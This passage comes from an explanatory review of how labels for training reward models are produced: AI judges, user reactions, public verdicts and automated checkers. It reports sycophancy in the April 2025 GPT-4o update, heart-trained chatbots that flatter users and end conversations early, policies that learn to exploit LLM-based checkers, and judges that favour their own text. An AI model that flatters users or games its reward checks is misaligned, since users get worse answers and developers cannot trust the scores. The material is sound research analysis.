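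The OPT policy in the table has 1.3 billion parameters and its annotator has 125 million. The Qwen policy has 7 billion and its annotator has 0.5 billion.

| Labels used to train the policy | OPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Human, all pairs | 64.4% | 61.8% |
| Small model, all pairs | 65.9% | 63.2% |
| Small model, its most confident 30% | 67.7% | 71.3% |

These percentages are win rates, not accuracies. Each is the share of prompts on which a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the trained policy's answer above an answer from that policy's own starting model. The table therefore shows that training on the small model's labels raised Skywork's score more often than training on human labels did. People might have preferred the policy trained on human labels, but no human raters compared the policies. If the small annotator and Skywork both favour, say, direct answers over clarifying questions,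 human labels will look worse whenever raters had good reasons to prefer the question.

The starting models also differ, because the researchers fine-tuned each one before DPO on the answers its own label source had chosen. If human labels produced a better starting model, DPO had less room to improve it. Afzali and colleagues make a similar point about why larger policies don't always get higher percentages.

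GPT-4 served as a second judge in a test with a 13-billion-parameter OPT policy. According to the reward model, training on human labels improved the answer on 56.9% of prompts, but GPT-4 preferred the trained policy only 43.9% of the time, so the two evaluations conflict on whether the training helped. A version of the method that weights pairs by confidence did better on both measures, at 61.3% with the reward model and 51.9% with GPT-4.

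That version keeps every pair and multiplies its loss by 2σ(g) − 1, where g is the small model's score gap. A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a gap of 2 gives 0.76. This weighting reduces the influence of close calls, where errors are common, but it doesn't address errors the small model makes confidently.

The 3.3-point gain for OPT is also small compared with the variation between experiments. In another comparison in the paper, with the same policy model and dataset, human labels reached 71.5% and confidence weighting 69.9%. The human-label results in the two comparisons differ by 7.1 points, and each comes from a single training run.

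Part of the benefit may come from choosing clearer pairs, whoever labels them. Training a policy on human labels for the same high-confidence 30% of pairs would test this. The small OPT annotator agreed with human labels on only about 62–64% of pairs, so its labels alone probably don't explain the improvement.

### Hostile comments on TikTok

Hakimi and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they tested their classifiers against human verdicts. They collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and used a language model to select the 25,974 that concerned immigration. The task was to decide whether a comment was hostile to immigrants. Crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments. The researchers used the 3,800 comments with one label each for training. The other 1,200 had at least three labels each, and the majority verdicts were used for development and testing.

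The researchers trained four small language models as classifiers on each set of labels. The table shows the models' average macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and weights both classes equally. A dash marks figures that the researchers did not break down.

| Training labels | Number | Macro-F1 | False alarms per missed case | Share of errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
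| Human | 3,800 | 0.732 | 2.1 | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | 0.739 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | About 25,000 | 0.750 | 2.2 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 3,800 | 0.710 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5 | About 25,000 | 0.735 | 3.2 | 21–39% |

With equal numbers of labels, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, and those trained on Qwen3.5's did slightly worse. GPT-5.2's advantage came mostly from labelling 6.5 times as many comments, and even with that larger set, one of the four classifiers did better with human labels (0.740 against 0.718). The full set of GPT-5.2 labels cost $28, compared with $316 for the 3,800 human labels.

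The overall scores don't show how the errors differed. Classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels produced more false alarms per missed case, so a moderator who used them would remove more legitimate comments. Classifiers trained on either model's labels also made a larger share of their mistakes with high confidence, so a platform that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators would catch fewer of them.

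The higher confidence may come partly from more consistent labels. Single votes from crowd workers contain a lot of random error, which makes a classifier less confident. Labels from a model that applies the same rule to every comment contain less of this error. The confidence comparison also used more AI labels than human ones, so quantity may contribute too.

Some of the AI labels' errors depended on the comment's topic. GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile at a rate 49 percentage points higher than people did, and Qwen3.5 at a rate 55 points higher. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall score noticeably, but an evaluator trained on the labels can learn to treat talk of borders as hostile.

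Splitting the question in two nearly eliminated a similar error for some comments about immigration. When asked for a single overall verdict, GPT-5.2 marked comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile more often than people did, by 28.7 percentage points. The gap fell to 0.7 points when the prompt asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The researchers had originally split the question for human raters, who agreed poorly on a single verdict in a pilot. Labeling comments about border control remained a problem under both prompts.

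### Text that resembles the judge's own

Judges can also favour text they wrote themselves. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback on 90 answers in which programming students explained in plain English what a piece of code does. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 pieces of feedback, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote 90. Three researchers scored all of it on five criteria for a total out of 10, without knowing which feedback came from o1. The o1 model then scored the same feedback with the same rubric.

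The researchers also rated o1's feedback above the average assistant's, at 8.50 points compared with about 7.9, so o1's preference for its own text was partly correct. But o1 exaggerated the difference by scoring its own feedback higher than the researchers did and the assistants' feedback lower. It underrated the assistants on recognising what a student had got right and on guiding improvement.

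Some of o1's scoring errors did not favour o1 itself. The researchers gave one assistant an average of 9.63 and another 7.03, while o1 scored the two about equally. Its overall scores also agreed less with each researcher's (weighted kappa of 0.31 to 0.41) than the researchers' scores agreed with one another (0.55 to 0.58).

Because this experiment used one AI author and one AI judge, it can't distinguish a preference for o1's own text from a preference for AI writing in general. Chen and colleagues cite other evidence of self-preference, including *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). They also cite work by Wataoka and colleagues that attributes the bias to familiarity. In that account, judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text to which they assign high probability. Models with similar training tend to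 assign high probability to the same text, so a judge from another company may share the bias.

How much a judge's preference for familiar text affects a learned evaluator depends on where the answers come from. Suppose familiarity adds 0.5 to the log-odds that a judge prefers an answer. If the judge compares an answer from its own model with an equally good one from a person, it picks its own model's answer 62% of the time, and an evaluator trained on these labels can learn to favor that model's style. When both answers come from the same model, much of the bonus cancels out, as a rater's leniency does in a pairwise comparison. Some remains if one answer is more predictable to the judge than the other.

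The same bias can also affect the final evaluation. Lambert notes that developers now use the same judging infrastructure to collect preference labels and to evaluate models. If a policy learns only the judge's style and its answers get no better, a related judge with the same 0.5 bonus will report a 62% win rate over the old policy, while people who don't care about the style would report 50%. Lee's and Hakimi's main results avoid this problem because people gave the final verdict, whereas Afzali's results depend on learned evaluators throughout.

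### Several judges with the same error

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, studied how language models use what they know about a person. Three people and five language models decided whether a fact about the user should affect the response to a new request, for 3,969 pairs of facts and requests. For example, a person's job might matter for career advice but not for a recipe.

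The five models marked 20–40% more facts as relevant than people did. They agreed closely with one another, while the human annotators agreed more with each other than with the models. A vote among the models would therefore have repeated the error and made it look more certain. A model trained on these labels to write responses would probably bring in unneeded facts about the user, such as mentioning their job in a recipe.

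The AI judges also overrated the finished responses. People found personalised responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, but AI judges generally rated them as improvements. Reward models trained on human ratings didn't fully solve this problem, since their scores correlated only modestly with people's judgements.

Human labels helped more with an earlier task, checking whether a conversation supported a claim about the user. Models often generalised too far, for example concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. Zhang and colleagues compared prompted AI judges with RoBERTa, a small language model they trained on human annotations.

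| Checker | Accuracy | Share of bad claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, annotators' instructions | 67.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.4, instructions rewritten after an analysis of errors | 58.9% | 97.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on human labels | 74.8% | 92.6% |

The published precision and recall imply that about 35% of the claims were bad, so approving everything would have been 65% accurate. They also imply that GPT-5.4 flagged about 31% of claims under the old instructions and about 75% under the new ones, so the change mostly made the judge stricter. A developer who changes a judge's instructions midway through labelling may therefore introduce a difference between batches that is unrelated to output quality.

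### Dividing the work between people and AI

Simply pooling human and AI labels may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained an evaluator on both, people preferred the resulting policy to its starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that much more AI feedback, or human feedback collected after a first round of training on AI feedback, might work better.

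Another approach is to have people label the items on which the judge is least reliable. Suppose 30% of pairs are hard, and the judge is right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, while people are right on 95% of easy pairs and 80% of hard ones.

| Who labels the pairs | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| AI judge labels everything | 84.5% |
| People label a random 30% | 86.3% |
| People label the hard 30% | 90.5% |

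The same human effort produces more than three times the improvement when it goes to the hard pairs, but someone has to identify those pairs first. A judge's own uncertainty can identify close calls, but it won't reveal mistakes like those about border control if the judge makes them confidently.

Choosing items well is also difficult. Hakimi and colleagues simulated active learning, in which a classifier selects the comments whose labels should improve it most. None of the four selection methods they tested reliably beat random choice. They suspect that selection had little to add because a language model had already narrowed the pool to comments about immigration, so the result may not apply to an unfiltered pool.

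People can also check a sample of AI labels and use the corrections to guide the rest, which is the approach behind Skywork-Reward-V2. A few human judgements can then influence a very large dataset, provided the sample includes the AI judge's mistakes. If a topic makes up 1% of the data and the judge mislabels half of it, a random check of 500 labels will include about five on that topic, two or three of them wrong. A reviewer could easily mistake these for random errors. Checking a fixed number of labels from every topic would make the pattern easier to see.

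### Learning from another evaluator's scores

A developer can also label new pairs with an existing reward model and train a second evaluator on its scores. This is cheaper than prompting a large judge, and the scores contain more information than a simple choice between two outputs. Afzali's annotators were also reward models, but their labels were used to train a policy directly, not a second evaluator.

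If the first evaluator scores answer A above answer B by g, the second can learn from the soft label σ(g). With enough data and a flexible model, the second evaluator reproduces g, including any part that comes from length or flattery, so the longer, wrong answer about the Moon would keep its lead of 0.5.

A reward model trained on an AI judge's labels can look much more accurate than it is when the developer tests it against labels from the same judge. Suppose the judge picks the better answer in 80% of pairs, and the reward model agrees with the judge on 90% of held-out pairs, so the developer measures 90% accuracy. If the model is as likely to disagree with a right label as with a wrong one, it picks the better answer in only 74% of pairs. That total includes the 72% where the model and the judge are both right and the 2% where the model disagrees with a wrong label.

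The second evaluator can be more accurate than the first if the first one's errors are scattered, as seems to have happened with PaLM 2's smallest labeller. Unfamiliar outputs are another risk. A reward model trained on short chatbot answers will also score a 30-page report, and the next evaluator can't tell from the score that it is a guess.

A larger annotator is still limited by the original labels. When Afzali and colleagues increased their Qwen annotator from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, its average agreement with human labels rose only from 62.5% to 65.7%. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise in the human labels. To measure how much comes from the annotator's errors, a developer needs new judgements from people who did not supply the original labels, or answers that can be checked without relying on opinion.

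## Labels taken from users and audiences

A developer whose product is in use can collect labels without hiring raters. Users tap a heart, copy an answer into a document or ask a follow-up question, and the product logs these actions. Labels can also come from readers voting on stories, editors accepting papers and programmers merging code. These people judge work by their own needs, which paid raters have to imagine. But they react only when they choose to, and most of the time they give no reaction.

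| Behaviour | Examples | Who responds | What silence can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reaction | Thumbs up or down, a heart | The few users who bother to give feedback | Satisfaction, dissatisfaction or indifference |
| Implicit signal | Copying, clicking, sending another message, moving the cursor | Any user whose next step happens to leave a trace | The user had no need for that action |
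| Public verdict | Votes, prizes, merged code | Readers who came across the work, or an editor or judge with the power to decide | Nobody saw the work, or nobody put it forward |

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users leave feedback such as a thumbs up. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, put a heart on about 0.1% of messages.

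Implicit signals are more plentiful than explicit ones but harder to interpret. A user may send a second message out of interest or because the first question went unanswered. Public verdicts vary in how clearly they show rejection. An editor who must rule on every submission explicitly rejects some, though a good paper may be rejected for lack of space. A story with no votes may have had no readers, rather than readers who disliked it.

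### Equally good answers, unequal reactions

Suppose users ask a chatbot for help with an email to their landlord. Sometimes it writes a finished draft, and sometimes it gives advice on what to say. Each kind of answer satisfies 70% of users, but users have far more reason to copy a draft.

| | Finished draft | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied | 70% | 70% |
| Satisfied users who copy the answer | 40% | 2% |
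| Answers copied | 28% | 1.4% |
| Satisfied users among those who did not copy | 58% | 70% |

If the developer labels copied answers 1 and all others 0, the evaluator learns to rate a draft as 20 times as likely to be good. With the log-odds as the reward and a penalty strength λ of 1, policy training would multiply the odds of writing a draft instead of giving advice by about 27. Data from more users would only make this estimate more precise. The evaluator would still score drafts above advice if drafts satisfied 50% of users and advice satisfied 90%, because users would copy 20% of the drafts and 1.8% of the advice.

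This is selection bias, and it is hard to remove. The last row of the table shows that most silent users were satisfied with either kind of answer, but in different proportions, so no single correction for silence works for both.

### Estimating what silent users thought

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction called ImplicitRM. It assumes that users copy an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act on it. When a user doesn't copy an answer, there are three possible explanations: they liked it but weren't going to copy anything, they disliked it but would have copied a better one, or they disliked it and wouldn't have copied anything.

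The method trains two estimators on top of a language model. One predicts p, the chance that the user likes the answer, and the other predicts t, the chance that a user who likes it copies it. For a silent user, the chance of satisfaction is then

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The evaluator trains on this number as a soft label instead of 0, while copied answers keep the label 1. The method recalculates the soft labels as the two estimators improve. In the example, uncopied drafts get 0.58 and uncopied advice gets 0.70. With the copied answers included, the average label is 0.70 for both kinds, as it should be.

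That calculation started from the correct values of p and t. The researchers prove that their objective is unbiased if the estimated chances match the true ones, but a copy rate alone gives only the product of p and t. A rate of 28% fits both p = 0.7 with t = 0.4 and p = 0.4 with t = 0.7. If the method starts from the second pair, uncopied drafts get a label of 0.17 and the average label is 0.40, which matches the wrong estimate of p and so doesn't correct it. To tell the two pairs apart, the method has to rely on how the networks generalise across answers. A developer could help by asking a sample of silent users what they thought.

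ImplicitRM also assumes that users who copy a response always approve of it, so someone who copies a wrong answer into a complaint counts as satisfied. The researchers leave errors such as misclicks to later work.

Tests of the method used three datasets with known labels and simulated which answers would draw a reaction. The table shows R², the share of variation in the true labels that each method's predictions explained.

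| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best of the other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Treating a missing reaction as dislike worked badly, but older methods for data without reliable negatives already recovered most of the lost performance. The simulation was also easier than a real product. In the simulation, an answer's chance of drawing a reaction depended on its true label, whereas in the landlord example it depends on the kind of answer. Even in the sparsest test, a tenth of the good answers drew a reaction, a far higher rate than that of hearts on Meta AI.

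### Recording what every reader does

Another way to deal with missing feedback is to record something all readers do. Chang and colleagues tracked paid online workers' cursor movements, and their gaze through a webcam, while the workers asked chatbots about topics of their own choice. In 695 comparisons, the workers saw two answers side by side and picked the better one.

Evaluators that used only the text predicted these choices about 55% of the time. A statistical model that also used how far down each answer the worker had read, and for how long, reached 64%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features partly from the same comparisons they tested on. With all features, accuracy was 61%. Cursor movements improved predictions more than gaze did, perhaps because people have to scroll through long answers.

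The researchers then trained eight small language models on predicted preferences. GPT-4.1-mini scored their answers on a ten-point scale. Scores improved by 0.35 points with labels based on the text features and cursor, by 0.12 with labels from a text-only evaluator, and by 0.11 with the workers' own stated choices. Predictions of people's choices surprisingly worked better than the choices themselves, most likely because the predicted labels came with a confidence level that the training method could use.

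The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate every answer, while an ordinary user may leave an answer open while doing something else. The model also requires a reader's movements as input, so it can label past answers for training another evaluator, but it can't serve as a reward model for new answers that nobody has read.

### Hearts as a reward

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on the hearts that Meta AI users gave to messages. They chose hearts partly because hearts were associated with continued use. If the share of a new user's messages that received hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher. People who already like a product may both give hearts and keep using it, so this doesn't show that messages that earn hearts make users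 stay.

The training set had a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the answer, and whether the answer received a heart. The researchers raised the share of answers with hearts from 0.1% to 10% so that the model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, had enough positive examples. This inflates the predicted chance of a heart but shouldn't change which answers score higher.

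The resulting model predicted hearts with an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that a message with a heart scored higher than one without in 85% of random pairings. The researchers also gave ten versions of the chatbot the same 10,000 prompts, and the versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts when they tried those versions. But the model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it gave justified refusals lower scores. The researchers considered it useful mainly for tone.

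They then trained three policies with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. Users saw responses from one of the three, chosen at random.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Violations on safety prompts | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

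The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can give many hearts.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry model and has no fixed zero. If the table gives raw scores, a drop of 0.25 means the helpfulness model predicts about a 56% chance that the baseline's answer would be preferred.

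The policies became more cheerful, and the largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They also learned to end conversations. Users often give a heart as they finish a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. Both policies trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the larger weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish.

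### Single reactions instead of pairs

Unlike ordinary preference data, a user's reaction covers only one answer, so the developer never learns how that user would have judged a different answer to the same request. A thumbs up could reflect an easy question or a good answer three turns earlier.

Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy an evaluator loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They kept one random answer from each pair in the Anthropic-HH helpfulness data, labelled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not, and trained an evaluator with cross-entropy. On held-out pairs, its accuracy was only 3% below that of a standard Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the difference shrank as the amount of data grew.

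This is encouraging, but the labels came from paid raters, not users. A rater had compared every answer with an alternative, half of the labels were positive, and no answer went unlabelled because someone chose not to react. The experiment therefore measures the effect of missing pairs but not of selection bias. A developer relying on sparse heart reactions from users should expect a larger loss.

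### Why Meta's character team kept reactions out of the reward

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the language model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained their main reward model on annotators' comparisons of answers. They also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes, give a heart, give a thumbs up or down, or write a comment. They concluded that these predictive models were unsuitable for training the language model directly.

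Users tended to leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs up later, once they had a concrete answer. So the model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions, even when the question had made the final answer possible. Users also gave many thumbs up at the end of a chat, where compliments and good wishes are common, so the model learned to reward flattery.

Another problem was that the share of positive reactions varied between tasks. Suppose 80% of reactions to image generation are positive, compared with 40% for romantic role-play, and the data contains equal numbers of each. An evaluator that detects only the task will be right 70% of the time if it labels every image answer good and every role-play answer bad. But it can't help choose between answers to the same prompt, because it gives them all the same score. The models also relied too much on how satisfied the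 user had seemed in earlier turns.

This can happen even when users are careful and honest, because they react to the whole conversation and the developer attaches their reaction to the latest message.

Nie and colleagues still used two of the signals, continuing the chat and giving a thumbs up, as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. They then picked fine-tuning examples from the ranked answers. This limits how much fine-tuning can optimize the policy for a flawed score. The decision also followed a failed version that had scored very highly on one of the preference reward models but slightly reduced how much people used the characters.

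The paper doesn't report how large each bias is, so it can't show which matters most. Its results also appear to conflict with those of Han and colleagues, but the two teams measured success differently. Han's team counted hearts, which the reward model was also predicting, while Nie's team measured how often and how much people chatted. A chatbot that says goodbye early could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Neither measure shows whether users got better answers.

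All ten versions answered the same prompts, so recognising the type of task can't explain Han's correlation of 0.95. It could partly explain the AUROC of 0.85, which compares messages from different conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy, which earlier appeared in paid raters' labels, became a public problem for OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

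OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The longer account was more cautious about the cause. It said the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales".

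OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift". Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much that reward contributed. What both Meta teams observed makes the mechanism plausible, but the episode is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

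The episode is better evidence about testing. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it. Such trials track thumbs up and down, among other things, so they can reward the same error as the training did. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

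### Public verdicts and written criteria

Developers can learn little from hearts and thumbs about why people liked something. Public verdicts are very numerous and come with long texts, so researchers can use them to test how much of people's judgement fits into a set of written rules. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements in a dataset called CreativePreferences, which covers coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

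The dataset has 42 prediction tasks. Some involve predicting whether gatekeepers will accept or reject a piece of work, such as a paper or a change to a program. Others involve predicting expert selections, such as prizes and magazine picks, or community votes, such as upvotes and citations.

For each task, the researchers compared three ways of predicting the verdict. The first uses only programs, which might check whether a code change makes failing tests pass. The second adds written criteria that a language model applies to each text, such as whether a story can be read aloud without stumbling. For the third, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict the verdict from the text and the scores from the programs and criteria.

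They used AUROC to measure how well each approach separated favoured texts from the rest. Since guessing scores 0.5, the share of the predictable signal that programs and criteria capture is

(AUROC with programs and criteria − 0.5) / (AUROC of the text-trained model − 0.5)

For upvotes on a Reddit forum for short stories, the two figures were 0.665 and 0.792, which gives a share of 57%. Some of the remaining 43% had nothing to do with quality, because a model trained on text can also learn clues to when or where someone posted a story. Removing such features lowered the text-trained model's AUROC by about 0.05, which would raise the share from 57% to around two-thirds if the other figure stayed at 0.665.

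Programs alone did much worse on some tasks that look easy to check. On a mathematics question site, programs that tested correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted (AUROC of at most 0.55), while written criteria reached about 0.65. People may choose the clearest of several correct answers, or the programs may check informal proofs poorly.

Programs and criteria captured the largest share of the signal in expert selections and the smallest in community votes. In academia the differences were modest, at 64% for paper prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. They were large in fiction, where written criteria matched the text-trained model on best-of lists but captured only 57% of the signal in readers' votes. The share not captured also tended to grow with the number of people who contributed to each verdict (a correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks).

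A small jury may follow standards that are already written down, while thousands of voters have many different tastes. Votes also depend on who sees the work. Spangher and colleagues controlled for features such as topic, venue and year, but vote counts still don't fully distinguish stories that readers disliked from stories that few readers opened. Expert selections were often the hardest verdicts to predict, so their shares are fractions of a smaller signal. Across all tasks, however, the researchers found no link between how predictable a verdict was and how much of it the criteria captured.

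The missing part affects which work an evaluator picks. When the criteria-based model and the text-trained model chose different papers as the most cited in a group, the text-trained model was right 4.4 times as often. It made better choices on 13 of the 16 tasks where this could be tested. The researchers did not train a policy against either model, so they don't know how large the difference would be after training.

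They call the missing part an articulability gap, but they don't claim to have shown that it consists of tacit knowledge, which people share but can't put into words. They tried adding criteria, rewording them, using stronger judges and combining the scores in other ways, and none of this closed the gap. Ruling out those explanations doesn't establish that tacit knowledge is the right one. They also don't claim that a model that learns tacit knowledge learns all of it.

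The gap also depends on the language model that applies the criteria. Two people who examined texts with large gaps could often name what the texts had in common, including clear writing, an unexpected twist and novelty. Some of the difficulty may therefore be getting a judge to recognise these qualities. Novelty is especially hard to judge from a single text, and the text-trained model had the advantage of seeing thousands of others from the same field.

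## Labels from checked answers and solution steps

For some tasks, a developer can label outputs without asking for anyone's opinion. A maths problem may have a known answer, a program passes or fails its tests, and software can check a formal proof line by line. These labels are cheap and repeatable, but each one records only the result of a particular check.

### From a check to a label

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a solution, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the answer key. It may match characters, allow a numerical tolerance or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. For code, the developer runs the program on a set of inputs and labels it 1 if every output matches the expected one. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every line follows by formal rules.

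| Check | What can pass wrongly | What can fail wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A right answer from wrong reasoning | A correct answer in an unexpected form, or any correct answer if the key is wrong |
| Unit tests | A program with bugs that the tests don't reach | A valid program that differs from what the tests' author expected |
| Proof checker | A proof of a formal statement that doesn't match the original problem | A sound argument in a form that the software doesn't accept |

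*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained an evaluator on labels from an answer key. OpenAI sampled 100 solutions per problem from a model based on GPT-4 and labelled each by whether its final answer matched the key. Every token in a solution had the same label, and the evaluator's prediction at the last token served as the solution's score. Researchers call this kind of evaluator an outcome reward model. With enough data, it predicts the chance that a solution's final answer matches the key.

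### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same trick turns 36/64 into 3/4, when the answer is 9/16. Grading with an answer key labels the first solution 1 and the second 0. It also gives a 0 to an otherwise sound solution if a slip in the last line makes the answer wrong. If a flawed method gives the right answer 30% of the time, an evaluator that can't tell whether a given answer is right learns to score the method at about 0.3.

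Lightman's team measured the harm from answer-key labels in a smaller experiment. They trained small evaluators on the same solutions with different labels, using a large evaluator trained on human marks for individual steps in place of human labellers. Whole-solution labels from the large evaluator worked noticeably better than labels from the answer key, even though the test was whether the small evaluators picked solutions with correct final answers, which is all the key checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, which the large evaluator labelled more accurately.

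In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning in right-answer solutions from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The share of these solutions with a faulty step was larger on harder problem sets.

### Checkers that reject correct answers

Rule-based maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with an AI judge on 500 answers to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. For example, it rejected 0.028672 because the answer key had the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. The 52 rejections are 10.4% of all the answers, so the share of *correct* answers rejected must be higher. The AI judge wrongly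 rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168.

The survey by Gupta and Joshi reports that rule-based checkers recognise 86–93% of correct maths answers on average, but only 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions. It also cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which found that 38.5% were correct. In another audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key. *TinyV* (2025) traces wrong rejections mainly to natural language in the answer or the key, as when one has "12" and the other "twelve apples".

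These errors depend on the form of the answer, so an evaluator can learn them. Suppose 80% of answers written as decimals and 60% of answers written as fractions are correct, but the checker rejects half of the correct decimals. Then only 40% of decimals are labeled correct, compared with 60% of fractions, and the evaluator learns to prefer fractions even though they are correct less often.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that wrong rejections became more common as the policy got stronger. Checkers based on language models were more accurate on fixed test sets, but policies learned to exploit them during training. The paper recommends using rules where they work well and combining them with a model elsewhere. In one training experiment that Gupta and Joshi list, repairing the wrong rejections raised the policy's final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. This modest gain fits the earlier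 finding that rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones that a policy can repeat.

Unit tests tend to accept some incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks, in which 15.3% of the programs sampled from base models passed the original tests but failed an extended set. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the additional tests also rejected correct programs. When language models wrote tests to catch such errors on larger coding tasks, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

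### A medical answer key

An answer key can be wrong. MedCalc-Bench tests how well models calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from clinical notes. To make its key, the developers used GPT-4 to extract values from each note and scripts to turn the values into a score. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the key in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. They found that one script counted the same value twice, and that one question required a correction for high blood sugar when the patient's blood sugar was low.

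The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each score five times without seeing the original label, and generally kept a result if at least four runs agreed. They estimate that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were wrong or impossible to compute. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves. Their answers matched the recomputed label in 37 cases and the original in 10.

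To test the effect on training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 cases, one with the original labels and one with the recomputed labels.

| Test | Before training | Original labels | Recomputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases labelled by physicians | 28% | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases with recomputed labels | – | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The experiment used the labels directly as the reward, without a learned evaluator. It therefore shows how errors in an answer key affect a policy. An evaluator trained on the same key might reproduce only some of those errors or add its own.

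The 13.5-point gap in the first row overstates the typical benefit, because the researchers chose those 50 cases for their large disagreements. The second row covers more ordinary cases, but its answers come from the same procedure as the better copy's training labels. On three other medical test sets, the advantage was about 1 point. The paper's confidence interval for the 13.5-point gap, 10.6 to 16.6 points, seems to reflect variation between checkpoints of the two runs. It is too narrow to include sampling variation in the choice of cases, since an accuracy near 50% on 50 cases has a standard error of about 7 points.

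### Marking steps by hand

A developer who cares about the reasoning can label each step instead of the whole solution. An evaluator trained on these labels is called a process reward model. The best-known dataset of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

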